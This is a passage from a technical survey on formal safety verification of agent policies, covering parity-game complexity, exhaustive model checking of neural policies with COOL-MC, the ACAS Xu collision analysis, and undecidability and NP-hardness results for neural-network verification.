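
Each call of the algorithm can start two others, one on a game with fewer priorities and one on a game with fewer positions, so the worst-case running time is exponential. Such cases seem uncommon in practice. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* (Calude, Jain and colleagues, 2017) reports that when Oliver Friedmann and Martin Lange compared solvers, they found that Zielonka's was still the most useful.

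### "Never unsafe" takes linear time

For the safety formula, computing one attractor solves the game. The highest number is 1, and it occurs only at positions (s, safe) where s is unsafe. Refuter makes every choice in the game, so Refuter's attractor consists of all the positions from which some path leads to one of these positions. An ordinary backward graph search computes it.

The search starts from (4, safe) and reaches the cells in the order the fixpoint iteration removed them. Under policy A it stops after the five positions of cell 4, and under policy B it continues to the other cells.

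For a closed loop with n states and k arrows, the game has 5n positions and 5n + k moves. Policy B's game has 25 positions and 33 moves. If the program stores a list of the arrows that enter each state, it looks at each arrow only once, so its running time is proportional to n + k. A program that repeats the fixpoint iteration may need n rounds and go through all k arrows in each. On a corridor with a million cells where danger spreads back by one cell per round, that program would make a million passes over the graph instead of one.

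A practical tool can, without building the game, search forward from the starting states, as in the corridor, and stop at the first unsafe state. This search is also linear, and it skips states that the policy never reaches.

### Games with many priorities

For other formulas, researchers have tried for more than thirty years to find out how hard parity games are to solve. Emerson and Jutla asked in 1991 whether an algorithm could find the winner in polynomial time, that is, in time at most some fixed power of the size of the game. The class P contains the problems that have such an algorithm.

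A positional winning strategy for Verifier is a table that serves as a short proof that Verifier wins. A program can check this proof in polynomial time, so the problem is in the class NP. Refuter's winning strategies give equally short proofs of the opposite answer, so the problem is also in coNP. Emerson, Jutla and Sistla proved both results. Marcin Jurdziński later strengthened them by showing that the proofs can be defined so that each game has exactly one. Calude and colleagues take these results as signs that the problem is probably not among the hardest in NP and might have a fast algorithm.

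Actual algorithms improved more slowly. Let n be the number of positions and m the number of priorities. An early algorithm by Robert McNaughton took about nᵐ steps, and later work reduced the exponent to about m/3. For games with many priorities, other algorithms took about n^√n steps.

In 2017 Calude and colleagues found an algorithm that runs in time at most proportional to n^(⌈log₂ m⌉+6). This bound is quasipolynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential function. With 1,000 priorities, the exponent drops from more than 330 to 16.

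Their method checks the play for a cycle whose highest number favours one player, say Verifier. A program could find such a cycle by remembering the last 2n + 1 positions, but the number of possible memories would be enormous. Calude and colleagues keep a much shorter record, with about log₂ n entries. Entry i refers to a sequence of 2ⁱ positions from the play, chosen so that the highest number between any two neighbours in the sequence is even. The entry stores only the highest number that has occurred since the sequence ended. Short sequences combine into longer ones as the play continues. A sequence with more than 2n positions must repeat a position, which means the play has gone round a cycle whose highest number is even.

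If Verifier follows a positional winning strategy, every cycle in the play favours Verifier, so Verifier's record eventually fills up and Refuter's never does. Verifier therefore wins the parity game exactly when Verifier can force the record to fill up. We can decide this by computing an attractor on a larger graph, where each position combines a position of the old game with a record. There are at most (m + 1)^(⌈log₂ n⌉+3) records, which gives the log m in the exponent.

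Other quasipolynomial algorithms followed, some of which need much less memory. *Parity games, the quasipolynomial era* sorts them into three families, based on separating automata, value iteration and fixpoints. In all three, the running time depends on which universal tree the algorithm uses. A universal tree is one that contains every tree of a given size and height.

Requirements on agents seldom have many priorities. The safety formula has two and the charger formula three. If m is smaller than log₂ n, the 2017 algorithm runs in time proportional to n⁵. Even complicated LTL requirements tend to produce more states than priorities. Calude and colleagues cite a translation by Nir Piterman that turns an automaton with k states into one with up to 2·kᵏ·k! states but only 2k priorities. For k = 10, this is up to 7 × 10¹⁶ states and 20 priorities.

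### The results of 2026

The fastest recent progress came through games with numerical payoffs. In a mean-payoff game, each move has a payoff, and one player tries to make the long-run average as high as possible. Replacing each priority p with the payoff (−n)ᵖ turns a parity game with n positions into a mean-payoff game. On a cycle that visits no position twice, the payoff for the highest priority outweighs all the lower-priority payoffs combined, because there are fewer than n of them and each is at least n times smaller in absolute value. The total is positive if the highest priority is even and negative if it is odd, so Verifier wins the parity game exactly when Verifier can keep the average above zero.

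Mean-payoff games reduce in turn to simple stochastic games, in which two players take turns, some moves are random, and one player tries to maximise the probability of reaching a target. Friedmann's doctoral thesis (2011) described the same hierarchy, with parity games at the bottom and stochastic games at the top, and called it a major open problem whether any of these families had a polynomial-time algorithm. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, skip the intermediate steps and replace the priorities with small additions to the graph.

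In October 2026, two groups gave quasipolynomial algorithms for games higher up in this hierarchy. According to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems in mathematics on the night of October 6. An unreleased OpenAI model had produced them. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a group of papers with quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games.

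The other result is in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026), which also treats the solution of a game as a fixpoint, but of an operation on lists of numbers. Each position has a value between 0 and 1, and the operation recomputes it as the maximum, minimum or average of the next positions' values, depending on who moves there. Repeating the operation leads to the right values, but sometimes only after exponentially many rounds. Soleymani and Farina instead keep a box that contains the solution and shrink each side to seven eighths of its length in every round. To decide which face of the box to move, they solve problems with half as many positions. Their algorithm solves simple stochastic games exactly in quasipolynomial time.

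These results still left parity games with quasipolynomial algorithms, which had existed since 2017. A polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games would improve on these. The polynomial-time algorithm that Kalai reported in late November finds the optimal strategy in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, which normally means that the players take turns and see everything. If it covers simple stochastic games, then parity games and model checking for the full mu-calculus are both in P, which would answer Emerson and Jutla's question after 35 years.

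The consequence depends on which games the algorithm covers. Soleymani and Farina list several types of turn-based stochastic game that are equivalent for this purpose, including those with mean payoffs and those with discounted payoffs, where later rewards count for less. An algorithm for any of these types would be enough, but one restricted to a constant discount factor would not, because the reduction from parity games needs discount factors that get closer to one as the game grows. In *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, from the same month, Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) still call a polynomial algorithm for simple stochastic games a major open problem. If Kalai's report covers those games, that description is out of date.

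In an earlier paper, *Attractors Is All You Need*, van der Heijden (2025) announced an algorithm for parity games alone that takes time proportional to n²(n + k) for a game with n positions and k moves. Soleymani and Farina, writing eleven months later, mention only quasipolynomial algorithms for parity games, so it would be unwise to rely on van der Heijden's result yet.

A theoretical breakthrough of this kind may not make model checkers faster. Björklund, Sandberg and Vorobyov (2003) pointed out that reducing parity games to simple stochastic games requires arithmetic with very precise numbers. Even the first step, to mean-payoff games, turns a game with 1,000 positions and priorities up to 10 into one with payoffs as large as 10³⁰. Engineers who want evidence they can check may also need the algorithm to find a winning strategy as well as the winner. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff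 Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) found that knowing the value of every position does not make it easy to find a good strategy. Kalai's report is encouraging because it describes an algorithm that finds the strategy itself.

### What limits a safety check

The fifth premise of the argument for a certificate was that the available time and memory are enough to solve the game. For "never unsafe", the theory of parity games has never been the obstacle, because the search has been linear since at least 1991.

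The obstacle is the number of states, which multiplies with every variable in the model. If a robot's position, speed and battery charge can each take 1,000 values, the model has 10⁹ states. A program that handles ten million states per second can search them in 100 seconds, and a table with one bit per state to mark those it has visited takes 125 megabytes. Adding a second robot of the same kind raises the number of states to 10¹⁸. The same search would take about 3,000 years, and the table would fill 125 petabytes.

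## Neural policies in finite environments, where the exact check works

A neural network affects the closed loop only through the actions it returns, however many weights it has. If the environment model has finitely many states, a program can find all these actions by running the network. A feedforward network, the simplest kind, computes its output from the current input alone, so the closed loop has no more states than the environment model. This answers the objection that learned policies have no finite state space, at least for feedforward networks. If the policy also always returns the same action for the same observation, the check works just as it did for the corridor.

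### Running the network once per state

The forward search needs only one addition, which is to run the network wherever it needs an action.

1. Mark the initial states and put them in a queue.
2. Take a state s from the queue. If s is unsafe, stop and return the path that led to it.
3. Compute the observation O(s) and run the network on it to get an action.
4. Find the states that the environment model allows after that action. Mark those that have no mark yet and add them to the queue.
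5. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty.

When the queue is empty, the marked states include all the initial states, every marked state is safe, and every arrow from a marked state leads to another marked state. No run can leave this set, so no run reaches an unsafe state. If the program also stores the arrows, it has the whole reachable part of the closed loop and can check any other mu-calculus formula on it.

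The program evaluates the network once for each reachable safe state and does one look-up for each arrow. If a network stored policy A or policy B, it would run the network four times, once for each cell outside the pit.

The program never examines the network's weights, so the number of layers affects only how long each evaluation takes. Methods that reason about the weights can slow down much more as the network grows. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues point out in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) that the running time of Reluplex, an early solver of this kind, grows exponentially with the size of the network. The policy doesn't have to be a neural network, and *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) applies the same kind of check to policies computed by quantum circuits.

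The exact check also works when the policy's input is large. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a policy that chooses drug doses from 47 measurements of a patient. These measurements have a vast number of possible combinations, but the environment model has only 717 states, so the policy can receive at most 717 different inputs.

Running the network also meets the second premise of the argument for a certificate, that whoever builds the closed loop knows which action the policy takes in each state. But the program must record the action the agent will actually take, because a network sometimes gives its highest score to an unavailable action, such as buying shares without money. In that case, the tool described next takes the first available action in alphabetical order. The certificate doesn't cover the same network with a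 different fallback rule, because that is a different policy. It also doesn't cover the network after further training, or on a machine whose arithmetic gives a different top action.

### COOL-MC

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen, Junges and Pérez, 2022) presents a tool that performs this search. The user describes the environment in PRISM, a language for probabilistic transition systems, and trains a policy by reinforcement learning. The tool runs the policy in each state it reaches, adds only the successors of the chosen action, and passes the finished graph to the model checker Storm. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on Storm, which can also compute the best possible policy for a model.

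Storm checks formulas of PCTL, a variant of CTL that replaces "on all runs" and "on some run" with bounds on probability. "Never unsafe" becomes "the probability of reaching an unsafe state is 0".

In one test, a taxi had to carry passengers across a grid without running out of fuel. The environment model had 8,576 states, but the trained policy reached only 252 of them, with 507 transitions. COOL-MC built this graph in under five seconds. The probability of running out of fuel was 0, which certifies that the taxi never runs out in this model when this network controls it.

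Often the check shows that a policy can reach an unsafe state. The bridge-maintenance paper, also titled *COOL-MC*, examines a network that decides each year how to repair three bridges over a 20-year plan. The network has four hidden layers of 512 neurons and roughly 800,000 weights. The policy reached 27,856 of the model's 156,579 states. The whole check took 51 seconds and found a 3.55 percent chance that a bridge fails, although Storm showed that another policy reduces this chance to zero.

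The check also showed that the policy has about a 1.2 in a million chance of spending its entire budget. A tester would need to simulate about 850,000 plans, on average, to see this happen once.

How much the search saves depends on the environment. The taxi policy visits 3 percent of the states in its model. The sepsis policy can reach all 717 states in its model because patients arrive in many different conditions, so fixing the policy reduces only the number of arrows, from 112,821 to 35,045.

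### Right in most states, wrong on the route

A policy can choose well in nearly every state and still be unsafe. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had two language models write the weights of small networks, instead of training them, and checked the networks with COOL-MC. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it had fewer than four units of fuel.

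One of these networks chose an optimal action in only 37.9 percent of the states, yet it met the requirement with probability 1. Most of its mistakes were in states that the taxi never entered. The language model then corrected the network's mistakes using a list of optimal actions. The new network chose an optimal action in 98.4 percent of the states but met the requirement with probability 0. Its few remaining mistakes were on the route that the taxi drove. Once the language model received the model checker's result, it repaired the network in one round.

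Gross also took six networks that completed two jobs with certainty and checked them on three jobs. Four succeeded with probability 1 and two with probability 0. Those two failed in states after the second job, where the two-job model had stopped. A certificate therefore covers only the environment model the program searched, even if another task looks almost the same.

A language model can also be the policy. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, turned each state into a written prompt and the model's answer into an action. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always gave the same answer. They tested only five small open models, with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the results are little evidence of how well today's strongest models would do.

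One of the tasks was Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a grid of slippery ice to reach a frisbee without falling into a hole. The agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Four of the language models fell into a hole with a probability of at least 0.96, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Even the best policy for reaching the frisbee succeeds with a probability of only 0.82, so 0.18 is about as low as a policy that tries to reach it can get.

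The fifth model, Mistral, never fell in. It never reached the frisbee either, because its closed loop had only four states and the frisbee is six moves from the start. The numbers fit a model that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top row.

The checks were slow mainly because the language models took so long to answer. One model that reasons before answering took more than four hours to answer for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state. On a stock-trading task, the same model had not finished after five hours, while checking the reinforcement-learning policy took less than a second.

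### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

The best-known test case in this field is ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft to turn left, turn right or carry on when another aircraft comes near. Its designers first computed the advice as a large table. To save memory, researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce an early version of the table in a thousandth of the space. The system chooses among these networks according to its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude.

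Most research on these networks checks one decision at a time. One standard property is that the system orders a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) still uses ten such properties, which give 186 tests. A network could pass all these tests and still let the aircraft collide.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters instead. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the closed loop has infinitely many states. They rounded the state to a grid before each network evaluation, so the network had finitely many possible inputs, and they described the movement of the aircraft exactly with geometric sets.

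They searched backwards from collisions, meaning states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude. Their first grid used squares 500 feet on a side, speed ranges of 100 feet per second and heading ranges of 1.5 degrees. Four squares cover the collision zone. Combining these with 11 ranges for the aircraft's own speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for heading, 5 options for the previous advice and 2 types of vertical motion gives 1,267,200 cases.

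For each case, the program works out where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It lists the grid states in that region and runs the network on each. It keeps only those in which the network's advice leads to the collision, then repeats the step from those states. If it gets back to a moment when the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, it has found an unsafe run. If it has no states left, that case cannot happen.

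The program usually found an unsafe run in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these runs on the original system, without rounding, and the aircraft collided there too. In one run, a fast intruder comes up from behind while the slower aircraft is already moving out of its way. The system then turns the slower aircraft back into the intruder's path.

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These favorable assumptions make the collisions stronger evidence against the system, because a system that fails in ideal conditions can't be safe across a range of conditions that includes them. They also make a proof of safety weaker, because it would cover only those ideal conditions.

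Bak and Tran did prove that the system with rounding has no collisions for part of the range, when the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. It applies only to the system with rounding, so an engineer relying on it has to build the rounding into the aircraft. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, aircraft using the original system can collide.

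Simulation would probably have missed that collision. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft started at different altitudes, and seven ended in a collision. In all seven, the aircraft receiving the advice was flying at 343 feet per second or less.

Bak and Tran also compared their method with an earlier analysis of a simpler system, HorizontalCAS. That analysis examined the networks' internal computations and took 227 hours of processor time. With the speeds fixed in the same way, their program took 61 seconds on 128 processors, or about two hours of processor time, to prove the larger ACAS Xu networks safe with rounding.

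Christensen and colleagues instead use exhaustive evaluation to correct the network. They run networks for two simplified versions of the system at every grid point and store the right advice wherever a network is wrong. In flight, the system rounds the state to the nearest grid point and uses the advice stored there, or the network if none is stored. For the horizontal version, the networks are right at 99.65 percent of the points, and the networks and corrections together take less than 5 megabytes.

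The corrected network always agrees with the original table at the grid points. This guarantee covers only single decisions. If the table's advice ever leads to a collision, the network will reproduce that advice, so a closed-loop check is still necessary.

### Policies that choose at random

Many training methods produce a policy that assigns each action a probability and samples an action accordingly. To check "never unsafe" for such a policy, the program keeps the successors of every action with probability above zero. The check remains exact because "never unsafe" depends only on which paths exist.

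However, most such networks compute the probabilities with the softmax function. If the network gives the actions scores z₁, …, zₖ, softmax gives action i the probability exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)). An exponential is always positive, so no action ever has probability zero, however low its score. The closed loop therefore keeps every arrow in the environment model. "Never unsafe" is then true only if no sequence of actions could lead to an unsafe state, in which case every policy is safe, trained or not. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) contains a related theorem that a softmax policy visits every state infinitely often if some choice of actions can lead from each state to every other.

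Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, measured the effect on three small games. In one, Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. If the policy always takes its most probable action, it reaches 8,192 states and never collides. If it samples actions according to their probabilities, it reaches 40,960 states and collides with probability 1. In all three games, the sampling policy reached as many states as the environment model contained, so following the policy no longer made the search smaller.

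The simplest remedy is to always take the most probable action after training. If the random policy is never unsafe, this one isn't either, because its arrows are a subset of the random policy's arrows. The converse is false, as Crazy Climber shows, so checking only the most probable actions doesn't prove that an agent is safe if it still draws actions at random when deployed. The original version of COOL-MC checked random policies by their most probable actions. An engineer can also set all probabilities below some threshold to zero, rescale the rest and check the actions that remain.

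If the randomness has to stay, the certificate can only bound a probability. The program turns the closed loop into a Markov chain by weighting each arrow:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s, a, s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to s′. Suppose a random version of policy A goes right in cell 2 one time in a thousand, and one rightward move in a hundred is a slide. The arrow from cell 2 to the pit then has probability 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

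Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. It is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state. For every other state, x(s) is the average of x over the next states, weighted by P. Storm solves these equations for all states together. In the corridor, x(s) = 1 for every cell, because the robot keeps returning to cell 2 until it falls.

A useful bound for an agent that runs indefinitely therefore needs a time limit, and small risks add up quickly. If the chance of failure at each step is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million steps is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. An agent that makes ten decisions per second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. To keep the total risk over that period below one in a million, the risk per step must be below about one in a trillion.

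### Where listing the states stops

The bridge model shows how quickly the states multiply. Each of the three bridges has 10 possible conditions. There are 11 budget levels, 4 years in a budget cycle, 21 values for the planning year and a yes-or-no flag, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 × 11 × 4 × 21 × 2 = 1,848,000 combinations. Fewer than a tenth of them can occur, partly because the planning year determines the year in the budget cycle. A fourth bridge would multiply the number of combinations by ten.

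In the 2022 COOL-MC experiments, this growth became too much for a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. An agent moves on a square grid and has to avoid two moving obstacles, so the policy's closed loop has one state for every way of placing the agent and the two obstacles on the grid.

| Grid | States under the policy | Arrows under the policy | Time to build the graph | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
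| 10 × 10 | 100³ = 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 52 minutes | checked in 4 minutes |
| 11 × 11 | 121³ = 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 65 minutes | checked in 5 minutes |
| 12 × 12 | 144³ = 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 110 minutes | out of memory |

Following the policy barely reduced the number of states here, because the obstacles can go anywhere whatever the agent does, but it removed about three quarters of the arrows. On the 10 × 10 grid, this reduction made the check possible, since Storm ran out of memory on the full environment model.

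The memory limit arises because Storm was computing the expected time until a collision (471 steps on the smallest grid), which requires storing every transition and its probability. A search that only checks whether an unsafe state is reachable can discard each transition after following it. It needs one bit per state to mark the states it has visited, which takes less than 400 kilobytes for the 12 × 12 grid, plus some space for the queue.

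Running time is harder to reduce. COOL-MC built these graphs at 300 to 500 states per second, far below the ten million per second assumed earlier for the robot with 10⁹ states. At 400 states per second, building that robot's graph would take a month. Much of that time is overhead that better software could remove. One evaluation of the bridge network needs about 800,000 multiplications, so a graphics processor that performs 10¹³ multiplications per second and evaluates many states at once could run the network a billion times in under two minutes. A language model that takes one second per answer would need 32 years to give a billion answers.

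Faster evaluation does not slow the growth in the number of states. A third obstacle on the 12 × 12 grid would raise it from 3 million to 430 million. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full ACAS Xu specification would have about 1.2 billion points for each combination of previous advice and time to closest approach, compared with 53,792 in the simplified version. A finer grid also adds cases. When Bak and Tran halved the steps for position and speed, each range of headings and speeds needed 16 times as many cases, because there were four times as many squares and twice as many ranges for each of the two speeds.

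## Where the exact check ends: continuous states, memory and extracted models

An aircraft whose position and speed are real numbers has infinitely many possible states, so no finite grid can contain them all. The forward search then has no finite list to work through, and the first premise of the argument for a certificate fails. Some algorithms avoid the list by reasoning about whole regions of states at once, and they certify many systems. None of them can succeed on every network, because a ReLU network in a loop can run any computer program.

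### A network that runs a program

A ReLU unit outputs max(0, x), so it either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once we know which units do which, the network is linear. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ such patterns, so it computes a function with finitely many linear pieces. If the environment is also piecewise linear, the closed loop applies a piecewise-linear function to the state over and over, and its safety depends on which states it reaches.

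A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer to every instance in finite time. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows that certifying a network in a loop is at least as hard as the halting problem. The proof starts from a two-counter machine, a simple computer with numbered lines of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 unless the counter is at 0, or jump to another line if a counter is at 0. The last line is STOP. With a suitable program, such a machine can carry out any computation, so its halting problem is undecidable too.

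The state of the loop consists of the current line number p and the two counters. The table gives a slightly simplified version of the construction for a counter c, where relu(x) means max(0, x).

| What line ℓ has to do | Formula |
|---|---|
| Detect that it is the current line | a = relu(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·relu(p − ℓ) + relu(p − ℓ − 1) |
| Add 1 to c | c′ = c + a and p′ = p + a |
| Subtract 1 from c, but not below 0 | c′ = relu(c − a) and p′ = p + a |
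| Jump to line m if c is 0 | z = relu(a − c) and p′ = p + a − z + z·(m − ℓ) |

For whole numbers, a is 1 if the machine is at line ℓ and 0 otherwise. The network contains these units for every line and adds up the changes they produce, but only the units for the current line produce a change. The environment just stores the three outputs as the next state.

If we label every state at the STOP line "unsafe", the loop reaches an unsafe state exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could decide safety for every such loop would therefore also solve the halting problem. Schilling and Zimmermann's construction needs only six hidden layers and whole-number weights. They also show that one hidden layer is enough if it can be any width.

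### The same trick with bounded numbers

The counters can grow without limit, while a robot's position usually can't. Keeping the state within bounds still doesn't help, because a real number between 0 and 1 can hold any amount of data in its digits. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) used this to build recurrent networks that simulate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape.

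The part of the tape on each side of the head works as a stack, because the machine can reach only the symbol nearest the head. Siegelmann and Sontag store a stack of 0s and 1s as a number q in base 4. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, the digit 3 for the symbol 1, and the first digit is the top of the stack. Their units compute σ(x), which is x cut off at 0 and 1 and equals relu(x) − relu(x − 1).

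| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Put the symbol b on top | q/4 + b/2 + 1/4 |
| Read the top symbol | σ(4q − 2) |
| Remove the top symbol b | 4q − 2b − 1 |
| Test whether the stack holds anything | σ(4q) |

A stack with 1 on top of 0, for example, is encoded as 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Reading the top symbol gives σ(1.25) = 1. Removing it leaves 3.25 − 2 − 1 = 1/4, which encodes a stack holding a single 0.

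The digits 0 and 2 are unused to leave a gap between stacks with different top symbols. A stack with 0 on top lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top lies between 3/4 and 1, so a continuous function can tell them apart without a jump. With 1,058 units, a network can simulate a universal machine, which runs any program it receives as input. Siegelmann and Sontag conclude that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether a particular unit ever takes the value 0.

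Far fewer numbers are enough if the function may have more complicated pieces. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon proved in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (1994) that piecewise-linear maps in two dimensions can carry out any computation. Their construction encodes each stack as one coordinate of a point in a square and stores the machine's internal state in extra digits. The square then splits into finitely many regions, one for each combination of internal state and top symbols. Within each region, a step of the machine scales each coordinate and adds a constant, so each region gives one linear piece of the map.

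In 2023, nobody knew whether an algorithm exists that decides reachability for one-dimensional piecewise affine maps, even those with just two pieces. *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023) lists this among the most basic open problems about such systems.

### What an algorithm can still do

Undecidability rules out an algorithm that works for every network, but we may still be able to prove a particular one safe. Suppose a loop's state starts between 0 and 1, is halved at every step, and is unsafe above 2. Halving a number between 0 and 1 gives another number in that range, so the loop is safe forever. However, no general method can always find such an argument when one is needed.

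It is also easier to confirm that a loop is unsafe than that it is safe. For a ReLU network and an environment with finitely many linear pieces, a program can compute the region that the loop reaches after one step, then after two steps, and so on. The program finds the accident after finitely many steps if the loop is unsafe, but may run forever if it is safe. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this for a wider class of environments, which they describe by automata that read the digits of real numbers. A certificate needs an algorithm that always finishes on safe systems, and this one is guaranteed to finish only on unsafe ones.

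A time limit makes the question decidable. Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016), in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability*, asked whether a continuous piecewise-linear map leads from one region to another within T steps. In two or more dimensions, this problem is NP-complete if the input size grows in proportion to T, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2020), Akintunde, Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio studied this question for agents with ReLU networks in environments that can respond to an action in several ways, as in the corridor. They proved that it is undecidable whether such a system can reach a given set of states. They then restricted CTL to formulas whose temporal operators all have a limit on the number of steps, such as "on every run, the agent stays safe for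 the next ten steps". Checking these formulas is decidable, but at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A robot proved safe for ten steps may still fall on the eleventh, unless a further argument shows that the ten steps lead back to the states where the proof began.

Another option is to consider only systems that don't depend on infinitely precise numbers. The constructions above store programs in the far digits of a number, where the slightest noise would destroy them. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) studies systems in which noise may shift the result of each step by less than ε. A system is robust if every point it can reach for all ε > 0 is also reachable without noise.

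Reachability is decidable for robust systems because one of two searches must succeed. The first looks for an exact run to the target. The second tries smaller and smaller noise levels ε, looking for one at which even the noisy system misses the target. If ε = 2^(−q(n)) is small enough for some polynomial q of the input size n, and the system is reasonably smooth and stays in a closed box, the problem needs only polynomial memory.

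This result makes undecidability less of a problem in practice, because an aircraft that avoids a collision only when every number is exact isn't safe to fly. But the engineer doesn't know beforehand whether a system is robust, and if it isn't, both searches can run forever.

### Finite, but far too large

Someone could object that all these proofs use real numbers, while the processor that runs a policy stores each number in 32 or 64 bits. The policy therefore has finitely many possible inputs. In 32 bits, the base-4 stack above holds only 16 symbols, so it can't serve as an unlimited tape. If the environment model also rounds its numbers, the whole closed loop has finitely many states.

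The objection is correct and restores the first premise, but the search is still impossible because the fifth premise, that the time and memory are sufficient, now fails. A program that evaluates a network ten million times per second would take about seven minutes to try every value of a single 32-bit input, and about 58,000 years to try every combination of two. Ten inputs have 2³²⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. A table with one bit for each would need more than 10¹⁶ bits for every atom in the observable universe.

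Rounding doesn't guarantee a fast check either. Bazille and colleagues studied piecewise-linear maps that round every coordinate down to a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ after each step. In two or more dimensions, deciding whether such a map leads from one region to another is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That much memory is enough because a program can follow a run while storing only the current state, which takes n bits per coordinate. The problem is among the hardest because a rounded map can still simulate a computer with limited memory.

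Rounding makes an impossible problem solvable in principle, though in the worst case it is still impractical to solve. Rounding also changes the system, so, as with the rounded version of ACAS Xu, a proof about a model with 16-bit numbers doesn't automatically cover a controller that uses 32-bit numbers.

### Even one decision can be hard

Verification can be hard even for a single evaluation of a network, without a long run. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) studied the problem of deciding, given linear constraints on the input and on the output, whether some allowed input produces an allowed output. A tool that checks whether a network ever outputs "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead has to solve this problem. Guy Katz and colleagues, who wrote the solver Reluplex, claimed in 2017 that it is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange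 repaired gaps in that proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with just one layer and for networks with very simple weights.

The proof turns a 3-SAT problem into a network. In 3-SAT, the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "x or not y or z". Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) recount the construction in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

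- For "x", the network computes relu(x), and for "not x" it computes relu(1 − x).
- For a clause, it adds the three results to get s and computes relu(s) − relu(s − 1). This is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is.
- For the whole list of n clauses, it adds their values and computes relu(sum − (n − 1)), which is 1 only if every clause is true.
- To exclude inputs such as 0.4, it also computes ½ − |x − ½| for each input. Between 0 and 1, this is zero only at the two ends.

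The network can output 1, with zeros for all the extra checks, exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method that works for every network would therefore also solve every puzzle quickly, and with it every problem in NP, since each of those can be quickly translated into a puzzle.

The problem is in NP because guessing which units are active makes the network linear, and a program can then solve what remains in polynomial time. A network with 50 units has up to 2⁵⁰ patterns of active units, or about 10¹⁵. Solvers can handle many networks far larger than this because they often rule out great numbers of patterns at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows how to guarantee that they always will.

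Quantised networks, which store their weights with few bits, are no easier to check, according to Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), who proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that the problem is PSPACE-hard if the requirement can refer to individual bits. Alsmann and colleagues corrected the common misreading of this result, that rounding itself makes verification harder.

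| What the checker receives | Linear requirements | Requirements on individual bits |
|---|---|---|
| Network with exact fractions as weights | NP-complete | not considered |
| Network already stored with a given number of bits | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact network, and the number of bits as a separate input (fixed-point arithmetic) | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

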